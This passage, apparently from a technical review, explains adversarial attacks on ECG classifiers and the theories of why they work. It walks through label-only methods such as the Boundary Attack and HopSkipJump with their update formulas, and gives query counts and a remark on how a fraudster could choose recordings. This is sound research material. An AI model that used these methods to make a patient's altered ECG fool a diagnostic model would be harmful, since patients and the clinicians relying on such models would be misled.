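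Even for images, the theory is in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a useful feature should also help a network learn good general representations of images, not just sort them into labelled classes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accept that non-robust features exist but show that many attacks don't use them. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and gave them adversarial examples built for the original. An attack that also changed the copies' output had probably used a pattern in the data, while one that didn't had exploited what they call an adversarial bug, a flaw specific to one network.

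Small perturbations were bugs much more often than large ones. Bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured adversarial images, and about 86% of those from an attack designed not to transfer between models went back to their original label, compared with fewer than 5% of those from an ordinary PGD attack.

ECG results show a similar pattern. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, trained several networks on the 2017 recordings, averaged their outputs, and adapted SAP to attack them all at once. With Han and colleagues' limit of 10, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 68.9%, so the attack flipped about 18% of the recordings that the ensemble had classified correctly. Han and colleagues had flipped 74% when attacking a single network. With a limit of 50, the ensemble's accuracy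 fell to 3.3%. Small perturbations may therefore exploit weaknesses specific to one network, while larger ones exploit weaknesses that all the networks share. The two teams trained their networks separately, so part of the difference between 18% and 74% could have other causes.

However, Han and colleagues' altered traces still fooled the classifier after added noise and splicing, unlike the fragile bugs seen in images. Testing these traces on several independently trained ECG networks would help settle whether they are bugs of that kind.

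### Steep responses

A Lipschitz constant limits how steeply a network's output can change. If the constant is K, moving every value of the recording by at most ε can change each logit by at most K · ε. The attacker can lower the correct logit by that much and raise a rival by the same amount, so the label is safe if the gap between them is larger than 2Kε. (*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) prints the condition as a gap larger than Kε/2, which is too weak. With K and ε both equal to 1, logits of 0.3 and −0.3 would pass, yet a shift of 0.4 in each would swap the classes.)

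This explanation is compatible with the linear one. For a linear classifier, the maximum steepness of the logit difference, measured against the largest change in any one input value, is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example with 9,000 values, that sum is 94.9, so a logit difference of 2 is safe only while ε stays below 0.021, the same threshold as before. A network can become steep because many small effects add up or because it gives a large weight to a non-robust feature.

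Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, tested this idea on MIT-BIH heartbeats. They built networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a value chosen in advance, and compared them with an ordinary convolutional network whose calculated bound was much larger. Networks with lower bounds were more robust but less accurate. Steepness therefore affects the robustness of ECG classifiers, but some of it seems to help with diagnosis.

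However, a large calculated bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is weak evidence that the network is vulnerable. Computing the true constant is intractable for large networks, so researchers calculate an upper bound that may be far too high. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) shows that classifiers with strong guarantees based on this constant exist, and attributes much of the difficulty to the methods for computing it. Even the true constant is determined by the network's steepest point, which may be far from any real ECG.

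### Too few recordings, or too many kinds of heart

Early researchers suspected that the models were trained on too little data. Even thousands of recordings occupy a tiny part of a space with 9,000 dimensions, and training doesn't determine what a network does in the rest of that space. MIT-BIH, for example, contains a large number of heartbeats, but they come from only 47 people.

A shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation, since networks also fail on slightly altered copies of their own training examples. The ECG evidence is indirect. When Yang and colleagues replaced their realistic adversarial training examples with ones made by altering the raw signal, the performance of their model for children's hearts fell most on severely weak pumping, for which they had little data. But they did not vary the amount of training data to see how it affected how easily the network could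 be fooled. *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* (2020) also used a small, difficult dataset and made no such comparison. Han and colleagues left the question open in 2019, and the large pretrained ECG models of 2026 would make it possible to answer.

Unequal class sizes may be another cause. A network trained mostly on normal ECGs might be biased towards predicting "normal", in which case making an arrhythmia pass as normal should be the easiest attack. But most of the rare failures of Chen and colleagues' L2 attack were attempts to do this. With so few failures, this is only weak evidence against the idea.

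Two healthy people can have ECGs that differ far more than an original and its adversarial version, so a small distance between two signals is weak evidence that they deserve the same label. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, found this in data from activity sensors. A standard attack moved some signals by 1.5 or more at their most altered point, while many pairs of signals from different activities differed by less than that at every point. Belkhouja and Doppa conclude that some supposed adversarial examples may belong to another class, in which case the classifier's new answer is not a mistake. That is possible, but most changes of a given size don't turn one real signal into another, and the clinicians who read SAP traces almost always gave them the original class.

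### Other ways for two signals to be alike

Belkhouja and Doppa propose comparing signals by summary statistics. Their attack keeps an altered signal's mean, standard deviation, root mean square and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how heavy their extremes are) close to the original's. On several datasets it fooled networks that had trained on standard adversarial examples, so those examples, which limit the size of each change, had not exposed all of the networks' weaknesses. But the experiments did not include ECGs, and these statistics can miss changes in heart rhythm because none of them depends on the order of the values. Moving pieces of flat baseline from between some beats to between others could make a regular rhythm irregular without changing any of the statistics.

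Dynamic time warping, the measure that was too slow for Chen and colleagues, takes order into account. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) made it practical in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*. Warping matches each point of one signal with one or more points of the other, in order, and uses the matching with the smallest total difference. The signals (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) are 1.41 apart in L2 distance, but their warping distance is zero because the two spikes match. L2 distance uses only the matching that pairs points at the same moment. The best matching can't have a larger total difference than that one, so a given limit on warping distance allows every signal that the same limit on L2 distance allows, and more.

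Because the search for the best matching is the slow part, Belkhouja and colleagues pick a matching at random and keep it fixed during the attack. Each matching also gives a different adversarial example. The attack produced the target class every time against networks whose parameters were available to it, including one trained on an atrial fibrillation dataset. It also fooled many networks trained on PGD examples. The networks are therefore also vulnerable to changes in timing, which the linear example leaves out.

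Cardiologists check the timing of heartbeats, but warping can align the beats of an irregular rhythm with those of a regular one and leave only a small distance between them. A small warping distance therefore does not guarantee that the diagnosis has stayed the same. Belkhouja and colleagues had to exclude extreme matchings because they visibly distorted the signal.

### Why high confidence is no protection

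Softmax converts gaps between logits into percentages, and the attacker controls the gaps. In the linear example, moving each value by 0.05 gave the wrong answer 94% confidence, and moving each by 0.1 would raise that to 99.9%. The formula doesn't account for whether the recording resembles any that the network was trained on.

A model's confidence in a wrong answer depends largely on the attacker's objective. An attack that raises the loss, like SAP, keeps widening the gap between the logits after the label has changed, which explains why Han and colleagues' printed examples are misclassified with 100% confidence. *ECGadv* stops when the two logits are equal, so its examples should sit near the decision boundary and be misclassified with low confidence. A hospital that sent every low-confidence ECG to a doctor would therefore catch examples like those from *ECGadv* but miss those from SAP.

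Training on adversarial examples reduces a model's errors more than its confidence in them. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way, its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

Checking whether several networks disagree seems more promising, but ordinary networks tend to make the same mistakes. Wiedeman and Wang measured the share of errors that disagreement would flag, averaged over all possible alarm thresholds. For a group of conventionally trained ECG networks, that share was 14% on unaltered recordings and 17% under SAP with a limit of 50. Different random starting points had evidently not given the networks different weaknesses.

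### Everyday noise is a much weaker opponent

Real ECGs are full of interference, but a network that copes with it is not necessarily safe from attack. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) measured how much everyday noise affects these networks. They took ECGs from 2,678 people with normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or a depressed ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave), filtered them, and added real recordings of baseline wander, electrode movement and motion artefact. The combined noise had between a tenth and a third of the power of the heart signal, enough to be plainly visible on a trace.

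They then turned each ECG into one of two kinds of image and classified it with a network pretrained on photographs. When the network's ECG training data were all clean, baseline wander lowered its F1 score by less than 0.04. Electrode movement, motion artefact and the combined noise lowered it by about 0.1 for one kind of image and 0.2 for the other. SAP lowered the F1 score of Jia and Liao's network by 0.26. The networks and data are too different for an exact comparison, but conspicuous interference did less harm than a perturbation designed to go unnoticed. This is because, as in the linear example, noise unrelated to the weights mostly cancels out, and slow baseline wander cancels especially well where neighbouring weights have opposite signs.

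Training on noisy data mainly protects a classifier against noise. Venton and colleagues' network scored less than 0.05 lower on clean ECGs after training on noisy ones, so they recommend noisy training data whenever the quality of future recordings is unknown. Such training helps less, and less consistently, against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images after training with random noise. Li and colleagues got better results with time series, where adding noise during training cut PGD's success rate against one residual network from 87% to 66%.

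Venton and colleagues suggest that converting ECGs to images might weaken an attack, because tiny changes to the trace would hardly show in the image. They didn't test this, and an attacker who knows the conversion could often include it in the gradient calculation, as SAP does with its smoothing.

Natural changes can also be systematic. A new electrode or filter alters every recording in a similar way, and that change could line up with a network's weights. Han and colleagues therefore call for training data from many environments and from each new version of a recording device.

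## How does an attack work when only the predicted label is visible?

Gradient attacks start from the original recording and push it towards a wrong class. An attacker who sees only labels can't start there, because almost any small change to a normal ECG leaves the label "normal", so the attacker can't tell which changes would help. The Boundary Attack instead starts from a different recording that the model already puts in the wrong class, and gradually makes it resemble the original while checking that the model still gives the wrong label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) developed it for images in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Lam and colleagues adapted it to ECGs in 2020, and two physicians almost always read the altered recordings the same way as the originals.

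### One round of the search

An attacker who wants a recording of atrial fibrillation classified as normal needs a second, real recording that the model labels "normal". Public collections contain thousands of these. The second recording starts as a healthy person's ECG with its correct label. The attack then changes it step by step until a cardiologist would read it as atrial fibrillation, while the model still labels it "normal".

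Each round begins with random noise, one number for every value in the recording. The attacker removes the part of the noise that points towards or away from the original, which leaves a sideways direction. Let r be the current recording minus the original, d the L2 distance between them, and η the sideways noise scaled to length 1. The attacker takes a sideways step and then an inward one:

r_side = (r + γ · d · η) / √(1 + γ²)

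r_new = (1 − β) · r_side

The step sizes γ and β are fractions of the remaining distance d. Because r and η are at right angles, r + γdη has length d√(1 + γ²), and the division brings it back to d. The sideways step therefore stays at the same distance from the original, while the inward step covers a fraction β of that distance. The attacker then submits the result and keeps the move if the model still returns the target class. Otherwise, the attacker discards the move and draws new noise.

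In a two-dimensional example of the search, the original is at (0, 0) and the starting recording is at (4, 3), a distance of 5. The model returns the target class wherever y is at least 2, γ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. There are only two sideways directions, (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8).

In the first direction, the sideways step leads to (2.24, 4.47), still 5 from the original, and the inward step leads to (2.01, 4.02), at distance 4.5. The second coordinate, 4.02, is above 2, so the model still returns the target class and the attacker keeps the move. In the opposite direction, the same two steps lead to (4.92, 0.89) and then (4.43, 0.80). This point is also 4.5 from the original, but its second coordinate is below 2, so the model no longer returns the target class and the attacker rejects the move.

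A second turn in the successful direction lands on (0, 4.05), directly above (0, 2), the target-class point closest to the original. Six more accepted moves can bring the search down to (0, 2.15). It gets stuck there because another 10% step inward would end less than 2 from the original, where no point has the target label. The attacker has to shorten the steps to get any closer.

Brendel and colleagues' attack adjusts the two step sizes automatically. It first tests the sideways step on its own. If the decision boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the step, about half of all sideways moves from a point on it should keep the label. The attack shortens the sideways step when far fewer do and lengthens it when half or more do. It adjusts the inward step by that step's own success rate and stops when the inward step is close to zero. Lam and colleagues print a simpler algorithm, which tests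 the label once per round, after both steps, and uses one success rate to adjust both sizes.

The model assigns the target label to every recording the attacker keeps, so the attacker can stop at any time with a recording that fools the model. Further queries only make the change smaller. The search also treats everything between the submitted file and the returned label as a single unknown system, so in principle the same method applies even if the service filters or rescales the recording.

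### The same search with 9,000 values

An ECG of 9,000 values has 8,999 independent sideways directions instead of one. A random sideways step typically moves only about a ninety-fifth of its length in the most helpful direction, so the inward step has to be tiny to keep the label unchanged.

A typical query makes very little progress. The network takes recordings scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Two such recordings whose beats don't line up are about 134 apart in L2 distance, the square root of 2 × 9,000. Lam and colleagues ended at an average distance of 10.86, about a twelfth of that. If every move succeeded and covered 10% of the remaining distance, 24 moves would be enough. Their attack needed 31,564 queries on average, so a typical query reduced the distance by less than 0.01%.

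Attacks on images can take far longer. Brendel and colleagues ran theirs on a 50-layer network until it stopped improving, which took 1.2 million queries per image. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed about 16,000 passes through the same network and as many gradient calculations. But most of the visible improvement comes early. In one example, a picture of a dalmatian looked clearly like a tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still labelled it a dalmatian. In another test, ten runs on the same image produced only two different perturbations, both of similar size, so luck mattered little. Later methods need far fewer queries, and *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes one for images that works with fewer than 1,000.

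Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack against two of Clarifai's commercial image-recognition models, using only the brand or celebrity name that each model returned. It worked, although most of the perturbations were much larger than on public networks and left slightly noticeable noise in some pictures. Lam and colleagues did no such test in their ECG experiment. They ran a public network themselves and withheld its parameters from the attack, so they faced no fees, query limits or operators who might become suspicious.

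### Smoothing the noise

Independent random numbers make a jagged perturbation, which on an ECG looks like fuzz along the whole trace. Lam and colleagues therefore smooth the noise before each sideways step, using a Hanning filter. Like the Gaussian kernels in SAP, this filter replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. For a window of t values the weights are

hₖ = ½ · (1 − cos(2πk / (t − 1))), for k = 0, 1, …, t − 1

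The filter's weights rise from zero at one end of the window to a peak in the middle and fall back to zero at the other end. After smoothing the noise, the attack again removes the part that points towards the original and scales the rest to the chosen step size, so the filter changes the shape of the sideways step but not its length.

Lam and colleagues first attacked all their recordings with a window of 5 values. The results were still too jagged because with t = 5 the weights are 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the filter averages only three values. They then took the 10 recordings with the worst smoothness metric and repeated the attack with longer and longer windows. The average metric fell until the window reached 41 values and then rose, so they chose 41.

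At 300 values per second, a 41-value window spans about 137 milliseconds, longer than a normal QRS complex. For noise of a given size, filtering with this window lowers the smoothness metric by a factor of about 240, as calculated from the filter weights. The 5-value window lowers it by a factor of only 3.

The equations suggest a possible reason why windows longer than 41 made the metric worse. The attack smooths only the noise it adds, not the starting recording, so the final perturbation mixes smoothed noise with a weakened remnant of the difference between the two recordings, including its sharp QRS spikes. If a perturbation of the reported average size contained only smoothed noise, its metric would be about 0.0001. Lam and colleagues report an average of 0.01705, so nearly all the measured roughness must come from the remnant. A very long window limits the shapes available to the search,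 which may make the remnant harder to remove.

Smooth noise might also make the search faster. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, limited the Boundary Attack to slowly varying patterns and cut its queries on images to about a quarter. They argue that smooth changes are more likely than random ones to affect what an image network responds to, so the attack accepts more of its moves and redraws noise less often. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, used Perlin noise, a cloudy pattern from computer graphics, and raised the share of targeted attacks that succeeded within 15,000 queries from 33% to 57%.

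When Guo and colleagues applied the same restriction to a white-box attack, it still succeeded every time, but the perturbation was larger, with an average squared change 2.5 times as large. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) found that smooth perturbations had a significant advantage only against defended image models. According to Guo and colleagues, the attacks in that paper followed gradients. A gradient already shows the attacker which direction to take, so ruling out unpromising directions can help a random search more.

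On the evidence so far, the Hanning filter improves the look of the altered ECG trace, but we don't yet know whether it reduces the number of queries. Lam and colleagues don't report how many queries the attack needs without the filter, and Li and colleagues' experiments on other time series suggest that networks trained on those data are, if anything, easier to fool with high-frequency changes.

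### The experiment

Lam and colleagues attacked the 34-layer network that Andreotti and colleagues had released, which had a reported accuracy of 79% (strictly an F1 score). They drew 10 random pairs of recordings for each of the 12 combinations of true class and target class, or 120 pairs. Each pair contained an original recording and a starting point for the attack, both of which the network classified correctly. They ran their own attack and Chen and colleagues' white-box *ECGadv* on the same pairs.

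| | Boundary Attack with smoothing | *ECGadv* |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | labels only | parameters and gradients |
| Average queries | 31,564 | not applicable |
| Average L2 size | 10.86 | 28.49 |
| Average smoothness metric | 0.01705 | 0.02035 |
| Success as judged by physicians | 98.3% | 100% |

The Boundary Attack always fools the model because it keeps the recording in the target class throughout. It fails only if it stops while the change is still large enough to alter an expert's diagnosis, so the success rates mainly measure how physicians read the altered recordings. Two physicians classified the altered recordings and agreed with the original class for 118 of the 120.

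Both failures came from the 10 attempts to make the network label another rhythm as noise. Those attacks start from a recording full of static. If too much static remains at the end, a physician may well call the trace unreadable, and the network's label would then be correct.

The physicians also classified every original recording correctly, which is surprising for a collection where experts disagreed so much over the hardest cases. This is probably because the selected recordings were ones the network got right, and those tend to be clear. Attacks on ambiguous recordings might change a physician's classification more often. Lam and colleagues don't describe how they presented the recordings or what they did if the two physicians disagreed.

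No one tested whether the changes were visible, either. Lam and colleagues argue that an altered ECG may look mildly different overall, as long as an expert still puts it in the same class. This standard is reasonable for an adversarial example but easier to meet than Han and colleagues' test, in which clinicians tried to pick the original out of each pair.

### How big is a distance of 10.86?

Dividing the L2 size of 10.86 by √9000, the square root of the number of values in the recording, gives a typical change of 0.11 per value. The network takes recordings scaled to a variance of 1, so this is 11% of the recording's standard deviation. In a recording with a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts, the change would be about 0.02 millivolts, or a fifth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper. The same calculation for *ECGadv* gives 0.30, or 30% of the standard deviation.

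This assumes that 10.86 is the distance and not its square. Lam and colleagues don't say which they report, and it could be the square, since Chen and colleagues define their own L2 measure that way. If both figures were squares, the typical changes would be only 0.03 and 0.06.

The reported smoothness figures show that both distances are unsquared, so the larger estimates, 0.11 and 0.30, are the right ones. The smoothness metric is the variance of the differences between a perturbation's neighbouring values. The squares of those differences can't add up to more than four times the sum of the squared values, so the metric can't exceed 4 × ‖δ‖² / 8,999, where ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 size. If ‖δ‖² were 10.86, the metric could be at most 0.0048, but Lam and colleagues report 0.01705. The smoothness figure for *ECGadv* would also exceed its limit if its reported distance were squared.

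Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, used another label-only attack on a different network trained on the 2017 recordings and judged by eye how visible the changes were. They found altered traces less than 10 from the original practically indistinguishable from it. At 19.7, the median distance after up to 15,000 queries, they thought the change could pass for ordinary noise unless the two traces were side by side. They consulted no cardiologists, and their distances are comparable with Lam and colleagues' only if both teams scaled the recordings in the same way. If they did, Lam and colleagues' average of 10.86 is close to the point where the change becomes hard to see.

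### Did it really beat a white-box attack?

Lam and colleagues write that their attack "actually outperforms the white-box attack", given enough queries. Its perturbations were 61.9% smaller by L2 distance and scored 16.2% better on the smoothness metric. These are large improvements for an attacker who sees only labels, but the comparison favours the Boundary Attack in several ways.

The Boundary Attack minimises L2 distance, whereas *ECGadv* was designed to minimise the smoothness metric, with at most a small penalty on L2 distance. An attack that gives little or no weight to a quantity will usually do worse on it than one that minimises it. *ECGadv* also has a version that minimises L2 distance alone, which would have been the natural comparison on that measure, but Lam and colleagues don't specify which version they ran.

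The Boundary Attack also scored better on *ECGadv*'s own smoothness metric, but probably because its perturbations were smaller. The metric grows with the square of a perturbation's size, so a small perturbation gets a good score even if its shape is rough. Shrinking the average *ECGadv* perturbation from 28.49 to 10.86 would lower its metric from 0.02035 to about 0.0030. At equal size, the Boundary Attack's perturbations are therefore nearly six times as rough. This estimate relies on averages, which a few extreme recordings could distort, but the gap is large.

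The results are mixed when both attacks minimise the same distance. Brendel and colleagues ran targeted attacks, the kind used in the ECG experiment, on three image networks and compared the median squared size of the perturbations. The Boundary Attack's median was 10% to 74% higher than that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. In untargeted attacks, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's on four of five networks, but DeepFool, another gradient attack, found even smaller ones on three of those four.

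No label-only method can show that parameters and gradients are useless to an attacker, because someone with full access to the network can also read its labels, and could run the Boundary Attack first and then refine the result with gradients. If *ECGadv* produced larger and less smooth perturbations, better ones were available. It may have stopped too early, since it uses hundreds of steps per recording while the Boundary Attack used tens of thousands of queries.

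The sample is also too small to rank the two attacks by success, since they differ on only two of 120 recordings. If the attacks were equally good, both differences would favour the same attack half the time. The results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% for the Boundary Attack and 3% for *ECGadv*. For the one combination with failures, 8 successes out of 10 could reflect a true success rate between 44% and 97%. Lam and colleagues report average L2 and smoothness results but no measure of spread.

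They also chose the window length using some of the recordings from the final comparison, picking the value that minimised one of the comparison's two measures. The resulting advantage is probably small because there was only one setting to tune.

Still, attackers found small adversarial perturbations that left a physician's diagnosis unchanged, without access to this network's parameters or confidence scores. This matters more for security than which attack came first, because a company that keeps its model secret relies on hiding both.

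### When a wavy baseline passes for P waves

In one of the printed examples, the attack changes the predicted label of a recording from atrial fibrillation to "normal". The original recording has all the usual signs of the disorder, including missing P waves. The search starts from a normal recording with regular beats. As it moves closer to the original, the regular beats fade and irregular ones replace them.

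The finished trace has its QRS complexes in their original positions and still lacks P waves. The main difference is a slightly wavier baseline, which physicians consider typical of atrial fibrillation and which, if anything, supports the diagnosis. Lam and colleagues think the network mistakes the added waves for P waves. The physicians still diagnosed atrial fibrillation in all 10 recordings that the network labelled "normal" after the attack.

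The Hanning filter makes this explanation plausible. A normal P wave lasts up to about 120 milliseconds, and a 41-value window smooths random noise into low, rounded bumps of roughly that width. The attack therefore searches among shapes that resemble P waves and keeps those that preserve the label "normal". Still, Lam and colleagues inferred the cause by looking at the trace. They could have tested it by keeping the perturbation only just before each QRS complex and checking whether the network still predicted "normal".

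The reverse attack also exploits the baseline. In one example, the added noise makes the baseline of a normal ECG wavier and the network outputs "atrial fibrillation", even though every beat keeps its P wave and the rhythm stays regular.

A third example comes closer to changing the diagnosis. The original recording is labelled "other rhythm" because it contains a premature atrial complex, an early beat that starts in the wrong part of the atria and so has an oddly shaped P wave. The attack made that P wave look more like its neighbours, and the network classified the recording as normal. Lam and colleagues report that a trained eye can still pick out the odd wave. But the diagnosis depends on that one small feature, and a slightly larger change would erase it, giving a cardiologist good reason to call the recording normal too.

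## How many queries does an attacker need, and can they be avoided?

Lam and colleagues' attack needed 31,564 queries for an average recording. Later hard-label methods need a few thousand, and the most query-efficient ones fool many image classifiers with a few dozen, though mostly in untargeted attacks. These methods have been tested less on ECGs and brain waves, and it is less certain that they need as few queries there. An attacker can also avoid querying the victim model by building the perturbation on a related model. In 2026 this worked against private brain-wave classifiers that contained a public network.

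### Learning from the wrong answers too

The Boundary Attack throws away every move that loses the target label. HopSkipJump, the method of Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also learns from the failures. (This is not the Chen of *ECGadv*.)

A targeted attack again starts from a recording that the model puts in the target class. The attacker mixes it half and half with the original, checks the label, and keeps halving the gap until the mixture sits almost exactly on the decision boundary. For a recording of 9,000 values, the published settings make this about 20 queries. From the boundary point x, the attacker then takes a tiny step δ in each of B random directions u₁, …, u_B, all of length 1, and averages the directions according to the answers:

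estimate = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Here φ is +1 if the model returns the target class and −1 if it doesn't. Directions that lose the target label are reversed before averaging, so every answer helps the attacker estimate which direction leads deeper into the target class. The attacker takes a long step in that direction, halving it if necessary until the model returns the target class, and then runs another binary search back towards the original.

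In the earlier two-dimensional example, the original is at (0, 0) and the model returns the target class wherever y is at least 2. A binary search from (4, 3) stops at (2.67, 2), which is 3.33 from the original. Suppose the attacker draws the directions (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6), (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28). The two that point upwards keep the label and the two that point downwards lose it, so the estimate is

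¼ · [(0.6, 0.8) + (−0.8, 0.6) − (0.28, −0.96) − (−0.96, −0.28)] = (0.12, 0.66)

This is only 10 degrees from the ideal direction, straight up. A step of length 3.33 followed by a binary search lands on (1.24, 2), at a distance of 2.35, and no target-class point is closer than 2.

The binary search always stops slightly inside the target class, so +1 answers can outnumber −1 answers for no useful reason. The full method therefore subtracts the average answer φ̄ from each one:

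estimate = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b

With 9,000 values, the estimate is much rougher. If the boundary is flat near x, 100 random directions give an estimate whose cosine with the ideal direction is about 0.08, where 1 would be perfect. This is still ten times the cosine for a typical single random direction. The attack uses 100 directions in the first round and increases the number in proportion to the square root of the round number.

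In tests on photographs, HopSkipJump got slightly closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Both attacked a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection. Targeted attacks were far slower, with a median L2 distance from the original of 72 after 1,000 queries, compared with 9.8 for untargeted attacks.

### Searching for the shortest direction

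Another family of attacks treats the problem as a search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, define the quantity to minimise as

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λ · θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y

where x is now the original, y its correct label and θ a direction. Measuring g takes a binary search, and an earlier method that measured it for every candidate direction used about 20,000 queries per image. Sign-OPT asks only whether a slightly different direction is better, and one query answers that. The attacker goes the old distance in the new direction and checks the label. If it is wrong, the boundary must be nearer that way.

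In the example, the boundary is 3.33 away in the direction of (4, 3). Going 3.33 in the direction of (3, 4) leads to (2, 2.67), where the model returns the target class, so the boundary is closer in the new direction. It is 2.5 away, but the attacker doesn't need to know that yet. Sign-OPT collects many such answers for small random changes to θ and combines them much as HopSkipJump does. On images it needed five to ten times fewer queries than the earlier method. Cheng and colleagues found HopSkipJump slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT slightly better in the end.

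Ray search simplifies the problem further by moving every value up or down by the same amount, which leaves only the signs to choose. The attack starts with all values moving up. It then flips the signs in each half of the signal in turn, then each quarter, and so on, keeping a flip only if it brings the boundary closer. On a recording of 9,000 values, it would reach single values after 14 rounds of halving.

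Ray search would need changes to work well on an ECG. It shifts blocks of values up or down by the same amount, which would leave the same telltale square waves on the trace as FGSM. Its usual starting direction, which raises all the values equally, also has no effect on a model that subtracts each recording's mean.

### Budgets below a thousand

Bayesian optimisation is a standard tool for problems that must be solved in few trials. A statistical model predicts how well untried perturbations would work and how uncertain each prediction is, and the attacker tries the one with the largest expected improvement. This works badly with thousands of variables, so *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) searches over a grid of at most 18 × 18 numbers per colour channel and expands the result to a full-sized perturbation.

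With a budget of 1,000 queries, one attack fooled a 50-layer network on 67% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 10% for Sign-OPT. Its reported average of 46 queries counts only successful attempts. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the average is about 356.

It is a little surprising that this works with hard labels, because every answer is the same until the attack succeeds, and the statistical model can do little more than avoid perturbations that have already failed. Much of the gain seems to come from the smaller search space. In a test with an L2 limit, Sign-OPT succeeded on 44% of pictures in its usual form and 56% when Shukla and colleagues confined it to slowly varying patterns. Their own attack reached 67%. *QE-DBA* gives the optimiser a more informative signal, the distance to the boundary, and converges within 200 queries on ImageNet classifiers.

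The most recent of these attacks also uses the fewest queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give ray search a better starting direction without using any queries to find it. They generate random noise with the same mix of frequencies as the image under attack and keep only the sign of each value. When the search then flips signs, it keeps neighbouring values with the same sign together.

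With 50 queries, this attack fooled a 50-layer ImageNet network on 55% of 200 pictures, compared with 22.5% for the best earlier version of ray search. With 1,000 queries, the rates were close, at 97.5% and 93.5%. The attack also fooled four commercial image-labelling services on 75% to 100% of pictures, with about 20 queries per success.

Liu and colleagues explain these results by arguing that networks are most sensitive at the frequencies where ordinary pictures vary most. This explanation is less convincing than the results. In the brightness channel, which matters most, the correlation is strong for two of their three networks but only 0.03 for the 50-layer network, even though the attack also works well on that network.

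They probably also understate how well HopSkipJump works. In their comparison, it succeeds on only 21% of images after 5,000 queries when no pixel value may change by more than 0.05. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had used the same number of queries on the same type of network and reported that the largest change to any pixel value had a median of 0.017 across images, which would put more than half of the images within that limit.

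All these results are for images, and the 2026 figures are for untargeted attacks. An attacker who needs an arrhythmia to pass as "normal" can't assume that 20 queries will be enough.

### The same methods on heart and brain signals

HopSkipJump is the label-only attack that Nemoto and colleagues ran on ECGs. They used four query limits:

| Query limit | Recordings | Median L2 distance | Smallest L2 distance |
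|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 97 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

Each row uses different recordings, and the third has only 19, so the trend is approximate. Doubling the query limit from 2,500 to 5,000 barely helped. HopSkipJump averaged 27.0 at the largest limit here, while the Boundary Attack averaged 10.86 in Lam and colleagues' experiment with about twice as many queries. The networks differed and the scaling may have too, so this comparison neither shows that HopSkipJump is worse on ECGs nor confirms the fourfold saving.

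The last column may matter more to an attacker. Even with 2,500 queries, one altered ECG ended 6.4 from its original, close enough to look the same by eye. Some recordings evidently lie close to the decision boundary, so a fraudster who can choose among many recordings needs far fewer queries than one who must alter a particular patient's.

Hossain, Kamran and colleagues (2021), in *ECG-ATK-GAN*, tested their classifier against six attacks on single heartbeats from MIT-BIH. HopSkipJump did the most damage, reducing the reported accuracy from 99.2% to 71.9%, even though they had trained the classifier on examples of this attack. These figures appear to be averages of four yes-or-no accuracies, one per class, which are high whenever most beats belong to other classes. The share of beats labelled correctly, calculated from the per-class results, fell from about 98% to 44%.

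But this is weak evidence that the attack succeeded. Hossain and colleagues describe the altered signals as very noisy, with no clear pattern, so a cardiologist might well refuse to classify them. Stopping HopSkipJump too early would produce signals like these.

Researchers have also used hard-label queries against brainprint recognition, which identifies people from their electroencephalogram (EEG), a scalp recording of the brain's electrical activity. Qian and colleagues' 2025 attack, QELDBA, builds small perturbations from a limited number of label queries, according to *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026). An earlier attack, described in *Time-Frequency Jointed Imperceptible Adversarial Attack to Brainprint Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2024), required full or partial knowledge of the model.

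### Training a copy of the victim

The methods described so far need new queries for each recording. An attacker who expects to alter many recordings can instead use the queries to train a substitute model on the victim model's outputs. Adversarial examples made with the substitute then require no further queries, provided that they transfer to the victim.

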